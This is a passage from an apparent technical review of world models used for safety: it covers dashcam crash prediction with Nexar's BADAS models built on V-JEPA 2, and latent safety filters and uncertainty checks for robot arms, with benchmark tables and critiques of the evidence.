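V-JEPA 2 belongs to the JEPA family of latent-only models, whose training Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, set out step by step. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and hides some of them. One encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors. A second encoder processes the complete clip, which gives a target vector for every hidden block. A predictor network then estimates those targets from the visible vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks. In the still-image version, the loss for a hidden region is

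Σⱼ ‖ŝⱼ − sⱼ‖²

where j runs over the blocks in the region, sⱼ is the target vector and ŝⱼ the estimate.

The two encoders could bring this loss to zero by giving every block the same vector, which is the collapse described earlier. To prevent this, the program never adjusts the second encoder directly, but sets its weights to a slowly changing moving average of the first encoder's weights. Early in training, each weight in the second encoder keeps 99.6 per cent of its old value at each step and takes 0.4 per cent from the first encoder. The share it keeps then rises towards 100 per cent.

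This objective favours whatever helps to fill in the missing parts of a scene, such as the position of a car ahead and how fast the gap is closing, though it doesn't refer to danger. Like any latent-only model, V-JEPA 2 may still drop detail that is hard to predict, but its encoder's output is large enough to hold a lot of detail. For 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2 produces 2,048 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 2.1 million numbers for 3.1 million pixel values. Ha and Schmidhuber's system used 32 numbers per frame.

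### Clips that count near misses as danger

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes the public part of Nexar's data. A motion sensor in each camera triggers a recording when the car brakes hard or accelerates suddenly. Annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of these recordings into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. The public training set has 750 normal clips and 750 positive clips (400 collisions and 350 near-collisions). For each positive clip, ten annotators marked when the event happened and the earliest moment an attentive driver could have recognised the danger. These moments were 1.6 seconds apart on average.

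Counting near-collisions as positive examples avoids much of the survivorship bias in driving recordings, because BADAS learns from labels that mark the seconds before the driver brakes as dangerous whether or not a crash follows. Near misses are also much more common than crashes, so including them makes far more data usable. But they don't show the model how the collision would have unfolded, so it learns only that the scene is dangerous.

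BADAS takes two seconds of video as 16 frames, at eight per second. V-JEPA 2 turns them into 2,048 vectors, an attention layer condenses these into 768 numbers, and a small network converts those into a probability. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the encoder together with the attention layer and the small network. They trained two versions, BADAS-Open on the 1,500 public clips and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 proprietary clips, half of them collisions or near-collisions.

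### Older detectors and relabelled benchmarks

Before comparing BADAS with earlier systems, Goldshmidt and colleagues relabelled three older collections of accident videos. Many of the videos show accidents that did not involve the filming car, and warning the driver about these would be a false alarm. Such accidents made up 150 of the 163 usable accidents in DAD, 44 per cent of those in DoTA and 40 per cent in DADA-2000. The team discarded them and had ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates mark when they would have reacted to the others. The median was 1.7 seconds before impact. DoTA and DADA-2000 had no uneventful clips, so the team cut some from the opening seconds of the accident videos.

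The main score is average precision. It is computed by ranking all clips from highest to lowest predicted risk, finding the share of real events among the clips down to and including each real event, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of real events in the test set.

| Average precision | DAD | DADA-2000 | DoTA | Nexar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
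| Random ranking | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| DSTA | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| UString | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Camera-based warning program | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| BADAS-Open | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The Nexar column is the most informative, because that test set has 672 positive and 672 negative clips. DAD has only 13 positive clips after the relabelling, and a random ranking scores 0.89 on DoTA.

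The published accident detectors DSTA and UString were at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them to react to any accident in view. On Nexar's clips, they warned nine to ten seconds before the event on average, which is about the length of the clips, so they were in effect warning from the start. BADAS-1.0 warned 3.9 seconds ahead, still more than twice as early as the human annotators. It may have detected real early signs, or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of places where crashes happen.

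Goldshmidt and colleagues say that BADAS also beats commercial warning systems, but they did not test a commercial product. Their baseline is an open-source program that detects objects and lanes in the camera image and raises an alarm when an object comes within a set distance. Warning systems in cars usually combine cameras with radar, so the comparison shows little about them. Nexar's follow-up paper describes the baseline as non-commercial.

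### What the encoder already contained

BADAS may be able to predict crashes because V-JEPA 2 had already encoded the warning signs, or because training on crash clips taught it to recognize them. A direct test is to train the same kind of classifier twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with the encoder trained too. Nexar ran this comparison. *FLaRA* (Caselli, Trinci and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Florence and the fleet-tracking company Verizon Connect, also includes it.

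| Average precision | Random ranking | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar's own comparison | about 0.50 | 0.782 | 0.939 |
| Florence and Verizon, Nexar test | 0.50 | 0.804 | 0.866 |
| Florence and Verizon, DADA-2000 | 0.66 | 0.902 | 0.973 |
| Florence and Verizon, DoTA | 0.89 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Florence and Verizon, DAD | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.673 |

The 0.50 in the first row assumes that Nexar used a balanced set, as it usually does. Nexar's figure for the frozen encoder is the best score from three classifiers. The simplest, a single linear layer, scored 0.707.

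On the large Nexar test, the frozen encoder beat a random ranking by 30 points, and the retrained model beat it by 37. In Nexar's own comparison, the margins were about 28 points and 44 points. V-JEPA 2 had evidently learned a good deal about approaching crashes from general video, though the classifier still needed labelled crash clips to find that information. Retraining the encoder on these clips also improved it, by a large amount in practical terms.

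Caselli and colleagues had V-JEPA 2's predictor forecast the latent states of the next two seconds of video and classified only that forecast. The frozen model in the second comparison scored 0.804 this way, even though its encoder and predictor kept their weights from earlier training on clips of people handling objects. The forecast is computed from the present latent states, so the classifier may be using present facts that the predictor passed along, such as a shrinking gap. The score therefore doesn't establish that a general model foresees crashes. When Caselli and colleagues retrained the encoder and classified the present latent states directly, they got 0.862 on Nexar, almost the same as the 0.866 from the forecast.

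The forecast seems to matter more when the event is further away. Caselli and colleagues trained it with an extra loss that pulls the predicted latent states towards those of the real future frames. The resulting model's AUC, the chance that a random positive clip scores higher than a random negative one, was 1.3 points higher than BADAS-Open's half a second before the event and 5.4 points higher at 1.5 seconds. Removing the extra loss cut average precision on DAD from 0.673 to 0.256, although average precision can vary widely with only 13 positive clips.

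Most tasks need less retraining than crash prediction. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared video models on recognising everyday actions. On clean clips, a frozen V-JEPA 2 with a trained classifier did better than two other models whose encoders could be trained on the task. Crash prediction is probably harder for a frozen encoder because dashcam footage looks different from general video and the decisive object is often small and far away.

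Pavuluri and colleagues tried to find noteworthy driving clips without labels, with little success. They hid half of each frame from a frozen V-JEPA 2, trained a small network to estimate the latent state of the full picture, and treated a large error as a sign that something unusual was happening. This gave an average precision of 0.89, against 0.50 for a random ranking, but most of the noteworthy clips came from different datasets than the routine ones, and the score was separating the datasets. On 83 clips from nuScenes alone, average precision was only 0.29, against 0.24 for a random ranking. A simple probe trained on 437 labelled clips got 0.50 from the same latent states.

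That test set has only 20 positive clips, and they show events worth reviewing, such as reckless driving, but not necessarily crashes. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using a world model's prediction error to detect danger, because the latent states contained information about these events that the prediction error did not reveal.

In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) looked for computation that a crash predictor can do without. Zhou attached linear probes to seven of the network's twelve layers and tested them on 964 Nexar videos. Probes for physical motion worked best in the middle of the network. At layer 4, counting from 0, a probe distinguished an approaching scene from a receding one with an AUC of 0.88. Probes for the collision label worked best at the end of the network, where AUC reached 0.815,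 up from 0.691 in the first layer. Earlier layers apparently represent motion, and later layers combine it into something closer to an estimate of danger.

These probes cannot show what the encoder had learned before it was trained on any crashes. Zhou used a different encoder, VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, and trained it on 316 Nexar videos before attaching the probes. Probing the encoder before that training would have shown how much of the 0.815 it could already reach. The probes also give little evidence of what the classifier relies on. When Zhou compressed the network in six ways, how well a version preserved the motion information correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well it told crashes from busy but safe scenes.

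The frozen comparisons also do not separate the effect of training on crash clips from the effect of training on driving footage in general. An encoder retrained on dashcam clips learns about windscreen reflections, road layouts and camera shake as well as crashes. To measure the two effects separately, someone would have to adapt V-JEPA 2 to uneventful dashcam video, freeze it, and then train the classifier.

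The 2025 results by category suggest that learning to predict some types of crash does not carry over well to other types. The public Nexar clips contain only frontal events with cars and trucks, because Moura and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, animals and fixed objects. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tested BADAS-Open on the missing categories, recall was clearly lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and dropped sharply for animals. An encoder trained on general video has presumably processed many animals. If so, the model had not learned that an animal on the road is dangerous, and it needs examples to learn that.

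### Searching recorded driving for rare clips

BADAS-1.0 had the same weakness despite its 40,000 clips. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Beep*, write that it had too few animal crossings, night-time intersections and bad-weather scenes, which made its performance fragile. For the next version, BADAS-2.0, they used the old model to help find better data:

1. They ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled Nexar drives and picked out the clips whose risk score exceeded a threshold.
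2. Professional annotators confirmed or rejected each one, so that every clip entered the training set with a human-checked label. Clips that BADAS-1.0 had confidently but wrongly rated as dangerous went in as negative examples, to reduce false alarms.
3. They searched Atlas, Nexar's index of billions of road miles, for situations that were scarce in the old data. Atlas records weather, road type, time of day and visible objects, so they could ask directly for animal crossings, snow or overtaking.
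4. Annotators assigned each clip one of seven types, such as collision, near-collision or hard braking, and recorded when the event happened, who else was involved and from which direction.

The Atlas search is needed because a search by risk score finds only clips that the old model, BADAS-1.0, already scores as risky. BADAS-1.0 gave advance warning of only about two-thirds of the animal events in Nexar's later test, so a search by score alone would have missed many such clips.

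The new training set has 178,500 videos. A model searched millions of drives for dangerous clips, but the number of collisions and near-collisions rose only from 20,000 to 24,100. Most of what the search added was scenes that look dangerous but turn out fine, and the number of negative clips rose from 20,000 to 119,500. The set also has 34,900 hard-braking events, a category the earlier sets did not have.

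Goldshmidt and colleagues built a test of 888 clips in ten rare categories to measure the effect. The table gives the share of events that each model raised an alarm for beforehand, and F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. The event counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Events | Warned in advance, 1.0 | Warned in advance, 2.0 | F1, 1.0 | F1, 2.0 |
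|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 66.1% | 78.9% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pedestrian | 79 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Intersection | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Rain | 37 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Cyclist | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Overtaking | 30 | 96.7% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Motorcyclist | 25 | 92.0% | 96.0% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
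| Snow | 25 | 92.0% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 14 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | 435 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 0.88 | 0.96 |

BADAS-2.0 warned of 25 more events than its predecessor, and 21 of those involved animals or infrastructure such as poles and fences. In the other groups, the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms, which is consistent with the training set having grown mainly through negative examples. The model warned of one fewer pedestrian event, and the fog group is too small to support a conclusion. On Nexar's main test, the false alarm rate fell from 10.9 to 4.6 per cent.

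More than a fifth of animal events still came without advance warning. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute part of this to animals entering the road almost at the moment of impact. In those cases the danger appears on video too late for any encoder to give advance warning.

The BADAS-2.0 paper attributes the improvement to the data, but the model also has a new branch that predicts the latent state one second ahead, and it was trained with a new ratio of two negative clips to each positive one. No experiment removes only the rare clips. The test may also favour the new model a little, because BADAS-1.0 helped to select the test clips. If its false alarms ended up among the negatives, it was bound to do badly on them.

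Nexar also trained smaller models for use in cars, and these benefited greatly from pre-training on unlabelled video. A network with 22 million parameters, trained from a random start on the labelled clips, reached an average precision of 0.693 on the rare-category test. The same network reached 0.974 when Nexar first trained it on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos, using the V-JEPA method of predicting hidden parts, before the labelled clips. Its false alarm rate was still 20.6 per cent, and fell to 9.1 per cent after Nexar also trained it to imitate BADAS-2.0. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using driving video in particular, because no small V-JEPA 2 trained on general video was available. Nexar also does not say that the 2.25 million videos were free of crashes. The finished model takes about 6 milliseconds per prediction on a computer built for vehicles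 and robots, which is fast enough for use in a car.

### Outside checks and ordinary roads

Nexar built the models, collected the training data, relabelled the older benchmarks and designed the rare-category test. The main outside check is by Caselli and colleagues, who ran the published BADAS-Open weights through their own scoring procedure. On Nexar's test set they got an average precision of 0.852, close to Nexar's 0.86. On the older benchmarks, they got a lower score than Nexar for DAD (0.489 versus 0.66) and a higher AUC for DoTA (0.906 versus 0.70).

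Goldshmidt and colleagues report that BADAS-2.0 raised AUC on DoTA from 0.72 to 0.991, but the 0.72 is the 2025 figure for BADAS-1.0. An outside team got 0.906 from the smaller BADAS-Open, so much of the increase probably comes from a change in scoring. Caselli and colleagues did not check BADAS-1.0 or BADAS-2.0, and their check used Nexar's clips and labels, so it is better evidence that the scores were calculated correctly than that the test was well chosen.

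All of these scores depend heavily on the share of test clips that are positive. In the outside check, BADAS-Open separated dangerous clips from safe ones better on DAD than on Nexar, with an AUC of 0.925 against 0.851. Its average precision was much lower on DAD, at 0.489 against 0.852, mainly because 4 per cent of DAD clips are positive, compared with half of Nexar clips. The share is far smaller on the road. If BADAS-2.0 catches 90 per cent of events at its 4.6 per cent false alarm rate, 95 per cent of its alarms are real on a test where half the clips are positive, but only about 0.2 per cent are real at the one-in-10,000 rate used earlier.

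False alarms per hour matter more to a driver. A system that made one judgement every two seconds with that error rate would raise about 83 false alarms an hour. The true figure should be lower, because Nexar's negative clips begin with a hard brake or a sudden acceleration, and most driving is calmer. Neither BADAS paper reports false alarms per hour or per mile of ordinary driving.

The best threshold can also shift when engineers shrink a model to run in a car. When Zhou switched off half of the units in one part of the network, AUC, which measures how well the model ranks clips, fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. But balanced accuracy at the old threshold dropped from 71 to 58 per cent, because all the scores had moved closer together. Choosing a new threshold on held-out clips brought it back to 68 per cent. Adapting a predictor to one car is harder because, as *VAGNet* (2026) points out,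 it would require accidents involving that car. *VAGNet* suggests using the car's uneventful driving instead, which could at least teach the model what is normal for that camera position.

Unlike the world models in the previous section, BADAS cannot be used by a planner to compare braking with swerving, because it estimates the risk of the current scene and takes no candidate action as input. As future work, Goldshmidt and colleagues propose that the model also estimate a braking or steering path that would remove the danger.

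## Robot safety filters trained without examples of failure

Unlike BADAS, a latent safety filter checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after each action that a person or program proposes. If it could not, the filter substitutes a backup action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the method for failures such as spilling, which are easy to see in an image but very hard to write as an equation.

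### Finding the point of no return

The filter starts from a world model with an encoder and latent dynamics. In the main experiment, a robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles, and the world model learned from 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag cleanly, and in 150 it spilled Skittles on the table.

Nakamura and colleagues then trained a failure classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images. It gives a latent state z a positive score if the scene is safe and a negative one if a failure is visible. In the case of a spill, the score turns negative only once the sweets are on the table, which is too late to prevent it. Similarly, half a second before impact, the van in the earlier example has not hit anybody but can no longer stop in time.

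To find such states in advance, the filter uses a value function V(z), which the safety Bellman equation defines:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the next latent state that the dynamics predict for action a. The value V of a state is the lower of its own classifier score and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. Suppose the classifier gives +1 for safe and −1 for failure. At the moment of impact, V is −1. One step earlier the classifier still gives +1, but every action leads to impact, so V = min(1, −1) = −1. The negative value spreads backwards in this way to all states from which the robot cannot avoid failure. Taking the minimum also prevents later successes from making up for a spill, which they could do in ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) because it adds up rewards.

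An exact solution is impractical when a latent state has hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model's rollouts, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more during this stage. They also add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the training settle on a single answer:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

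where z′ is the predicted next state and E averages over the outcomes that the dynamics consider possible. The same training produces the backup policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

When the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value exceeds a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold is 0, but the Skittles experiment used 0.3 to allow for errors and delays.

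In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded run that failed, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen, while the value function detected it at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, a red block fell 36 per cent of the time without the filter and 20 per cent with it. On the real arm, a controller that had learned a bad grip on the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle each. A well-trained controller lost one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

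The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the dynamics model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so its training data must include some unsafe behaviour. More than one in nine of the Skittles recordings showed a spill, a far higher share than in ordinary data.

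### Imagined escapes

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the training data contain no examples of the failure. Their simplest experiment uses a simulated toy car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. It has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, and no training recording shows it entering the rectangle. When they had the world model predict a path into the rectangle, the car jumped back out to a safe position in the prediction.

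This resembles the van that disappeared from Vista's video half a second before the crash, but here the error also damages the filter's training. In the calculation above, the state just before impact got a value of −1 because every action led to failure. If the model wrongly predicts that one action leads to a safe state with a value of +1, the state before impact also gets +1, and the filter loses its early warning. The backup policy learns from the same rollouts and picks the action with the highest value, so it may learn to steer toward the falsely predicted safe state.

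Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found signs of a more general tendency in the Recurrent State Space Model, the type of world model behind the toy car. From unfamiliar starting states, its latent rollouts drifted towards the movements most common in training, while the rollouts of a model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly became visibly unstable. The paper describes this part of its analysis as qualitative.

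Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of the toy car's world model on recordings with no right turns, and the filter then classed positions as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. Leaving out recorded failures had the opposite effect, because the model then predicted escapes that were not possible.

Seo and colleagues tested how many failures the original filter needs by giving the car a circular obstacle and recording 1,000 runs by an expert program. The program never hit the obstacle or entered a state where a collision was unavoidable, so its recordings have the same survivorship bias as those of careful drivers. They then added varying numbers of runs with random steering. The toy world is simple enough that they could calculate the correct answer for every position and heading.

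| Random runs added | Share of data inside the obstacle | Balanced accuracy, original filter | Balanced accuracy, with disagreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

With no random runs, the original filter did no better than a coin toss. Adding ten raised its score to 79 per cent, although that share, 0.4 per cent, is still 40 times the one-in-10,000 rate used in earlier examples. The drop at 100 runs suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

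### Treating disagreement as danger

The last column of the table comes from Seo and colleagues' proposed remedy. They freeze the world model and train an ensemble of ten small networks (five for the robot tasks) to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks start from different random weights. Their predictions become similar where there is plenty of training data but tend to differ where there is little.

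Each network predicts a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. The disagreement u is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, however broad, the two terms are equal and u is 0. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the average is much broader than any one of them and u is large. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from chance, which more data would not reduce, and leaves the part that comes from a lack of data.

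The new filter replaces the classifier score ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. An action with a disagreement above ε now counts as a failure, even if the predicted scene looks safe. The Bellman equation then finds the states from which the robot can avoid neither the known failures nor unfamiliar territory.

The filter has to check the step into a state, because the state itself can look normal, as when the model imagines the car jumping to an ordinary place. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car that had to stay inside a band, using 1,000 safe recordings and none from outside the band. Balanced accuracy was 94 per cent for the disagreement filter and 78 per cent for a filter that measured only how common the predicted latent state was. The second filter classified 44 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. When it also took the action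 into account, its balanced accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on ordinary recordings, because they have no examples of unfamiliar situations. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms during familiar behaviour but not missed hazards, the reverse of the guarantee for filters calibrated on real hazards. In the band experiment, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter caught from 95 to 43 per cent.

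### What the caution costs

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs that included successes and failures. Seo and colleagues tested the filters with two controllers, DreamerV3, which learned by trial and error, and Diffusion Policy, which learned to imitate 200 safe runs. In one setting, they varied the blocks' size, weight and friction.

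| Controller and setting | Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, standard | None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| | Original | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| | Disagreement | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, standard | None | 44% | 4% | 52% | 0% |
| | Original | 51% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| | Disagreement | 15% | 28% | 57% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy, varied | None | 58% | 25% | 17% | 0% |
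| | Original | 62% | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| | Disagreement | 31% | 31% | 38% | 22% |

The disagreement filter cut failures by about half or more compared with no filter, and the arm also succeeded more often. The original filter made Diffusion Policy slightly worse, as one would expect if its backup actions aimed at escapes that did not exist. However, the disagreement filter replaced many actions, and with Diffusion Policy the arm often ran out of time. Seo and colleagues do not report how many of the replaced actions would have been harmless, so the unfinished runs are the best available measure of excessive caution.

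They also trained a filter on 1,500 successful runs and no failures, so it treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous. With DreamerV3 in the standard setting, the arm failed in 28 per cent of runs. This was only slightly better than the 30 per cent with the original filter, which had been trained on failures but had no disagreement check. Avoiding the unfamiliar worked well in place of failure examples in the toy world but poorly here, although the smaller training set may explain part of the difference.

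For a real robot arm playing Jenga, the world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed the tower collapsing or a similar failure. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the original filter and 8 per cent with the disagreement filter. All 50 sequences were unsafe, so the test doesn't measure how often the disagreement filter blocks safe moves. A human operator could still tilt and extract blocks normally with that filter on.

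If even the backup action leads to high disagreement, the robot stops and waits for help. Changing the colour of the target block did not trigger a stop, but drastic changes to the scene did. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm on a table, but a van in fast traffic may have no equally safe option.

The obstacle experiment shows a weakness of treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Driving off the edge of the map was harmless but absent from the training data, so the disagreement check would have penalised it. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch the penalty off there. A robot that works from camera images has no access to its true position, so somebody would have to identify the harmless unfamiliar situations in some other way.

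### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

The disagreement check works only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Berger and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on four simulated movement tasks and followed rollouts for 50 steps. Disagreement was a good guide to the reliability of a single step. But over longer rollouts, the latent states drifted back into familiar regions, where the networks agreed again even as the predicted movement got further from the true one.

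In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a toy car's world model on 1,500 recordings, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The latent states and actions on the patch were familiar, so the networks all predicted the old speed, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) that moves the switching threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its training target. It failed too, because the value function and its target both came from the same wrong dynamics.

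After each action, their own method encodes the new camera image as a latent state z and measures the error as its distance from the state ẑ that the dynamics had predicted, ‖z − ẑ‖. The filter then searches a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius that depends on recent errors, for the state with the lowest value. This worst-case value replaces the ordinary one in the decision to switch to the backup policy. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves almost as before. On the slippery patch, the error jumped, the ball grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

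Cao and Bansal adjust the radius at each step so that the error exceeds it in about one step in five. Each time the error exceeds the radius, the rate at which it is allowed to do so drops by 0.04, which widens the next ball. Otherwise the allowed rate rises by 0.01. A cap set from calibration recordings keeps the search close to latent states that could correspond to something physical. The filter uses the largest radius the cap permits until it has errors to work from.

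The accompanying theorem gives only a weak guarantee. With the settings of Cao and Bansal's hardware experiment, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75 per cent that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of a run's T steps. For a run of 100 steps, which lasts just under seven seconds, that is 62 per cent of the steps. The theorem also assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration runs, and backup actions may violate this assumption. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

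In the main hardware test, a robot arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The training data were 350 successful and 150 failed throws. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and the disagreement filter both rescued many of the failed throws, while the other two rescued hardly any. When they fed the filters camera images that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. The old images looked normal, so the networks in the disagreement filter still made similar predictions.

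In a simulated task, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With delayed images and altered time steps, the disagreement filter had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept classing states as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most runs in those conditions, though its unfinished runs also increased. Their filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this is within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

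The main weakness of this approach is that the filter becomes more careful only after a prediction has gone wrong. The car on the slippery patch had several steps to react. If the first wrong prediction is the failure itself, as when a stack gives way without warning, widening the ball afterwards doesn't help. The prediction error can also stay small when the encoder discards the hazard, because then neither the predicted nor the observed latent state contains it. Mootz and colleagues make the general point that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps.

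The ball also relies on nearby latent states representing similar physical situations. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, warn that a state close to the prediction can be physically impossible, which would make a filter refuse safe actions. Their example is a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate, where the egg may slide or flip depending on how much oil is on the spatula. They limit the search to outcomes close to the predicted distribution and exclude those that look unlike the training data. On a real robot arm, this reduced failures from 44 to 13 per cent. But a failure that no recording shows also looks unlike the training data, so the search would presumably exclude it.

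### A hazard specified by a picture

For all of these filters, the labels determine what counts as failure before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure while the robot is in use, by supplying an image of the outcome to avoid. The robot in the paper sweeps chocolates across a table, and the image might show chocolates in a forbidden corner. The encoder turns the image into a latent state, and the filter treats the current state as a failure when the two are similar enough. During training, any image from the recordings can serve as the hazard, so one filter covers many hazards.

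This approach works only if similar hazards lie close together in latent space. They did not in the raw latent states of a toy car, and the filter classed 48 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small extra network to rearrange the latent states so that their similarity matched the distance between the cars' true positions. This cut the share of unsafe states classed as safe to 8 per cent and raised balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 94.2 per cent.

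The extra network needs detailed labels, which for the sweeping task were the chocolates' coordinates in 300 recordings. The similarity of two piles of chocolate can be measured by the distance between them, but it's less clear how to measure how similar a smouldering cloth is to a fire. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the picture given to the filter resembles one the world model saw in training. Unless the recordings contained fires, there would therefore be no assurance that the filter worked on a photograph of a burning kitchen.

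### Avoiding the unknown or learning about it

The disagreement filter and the widening ball both keep a robot away from situations its world model predicts badly, but neither improves the predictions. This approach doesn't require anyone to start fires to collect training data, and a needless stop usually delays a robot arm by a few seconds. In the tests on blocks and tomatoes, this caution also prevented many failures that the original filter allowed.

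But the caution doesn't distinguish between harmless and lethal novelty, and it can perpetuate itself. When the filter works well, the recordings show the robot turning back before anything goes wrong. If engineers train the next world model on those recordings, it will again lack examples of what happens when the robot keeps going, just as logs of careful driving lack crashes.

Whether a robot should learn about unfamiliar situations or avoid them depends mainly on how much harm it does to collect an example. Spilling a bag of sweets does very little harm, and in the toy world 500 careless runs made the disagreement check unnecessary. Seo and colleagues suggest using the disagreement to choose what a robot should explore next, so that its refusals would show which data is missing. They leave open how a robot could explore safely. For hazards such as injuries to people, it would need a simulator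 or recordings from elsewhere.

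## Overheating and spills that a cooking robot cannot foresee

The safety filters in the previous section failed mainly in situations with few training recordings. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied a robot whose training data contained plenty of failures but whose colour camera did not record the quantity that made the situation dangerous. The robot arm had to keep a pan of wax from overheating in one task and avoid spilling rice in the other. For each task, they trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour images and readings from a second sensor.

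They distinguish two faults. An estimation gap exists when the latent state does not determine whether the present situation is safe. For example, a colour image cannot show whether wax is just below or just above its temperature limit, because the wax looks much the same either way. A prediction gap exists when the latent state shows a failure that has happened but gives no reliable sign beforehand. Rice spilled on a table is easy to see, but an opaque bottle looks the same full or empty until rice comes out.

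### Wax on a hot plate

The arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and could move it only up and down. A person steered the arm through 180 recordings while a colour camera and a thermal camera filmed the pan. A program labelled a moment as a failure when the wax's average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. Some of the wax has usually melted visibly by then, so the colour images also give a rough sign of overheating.

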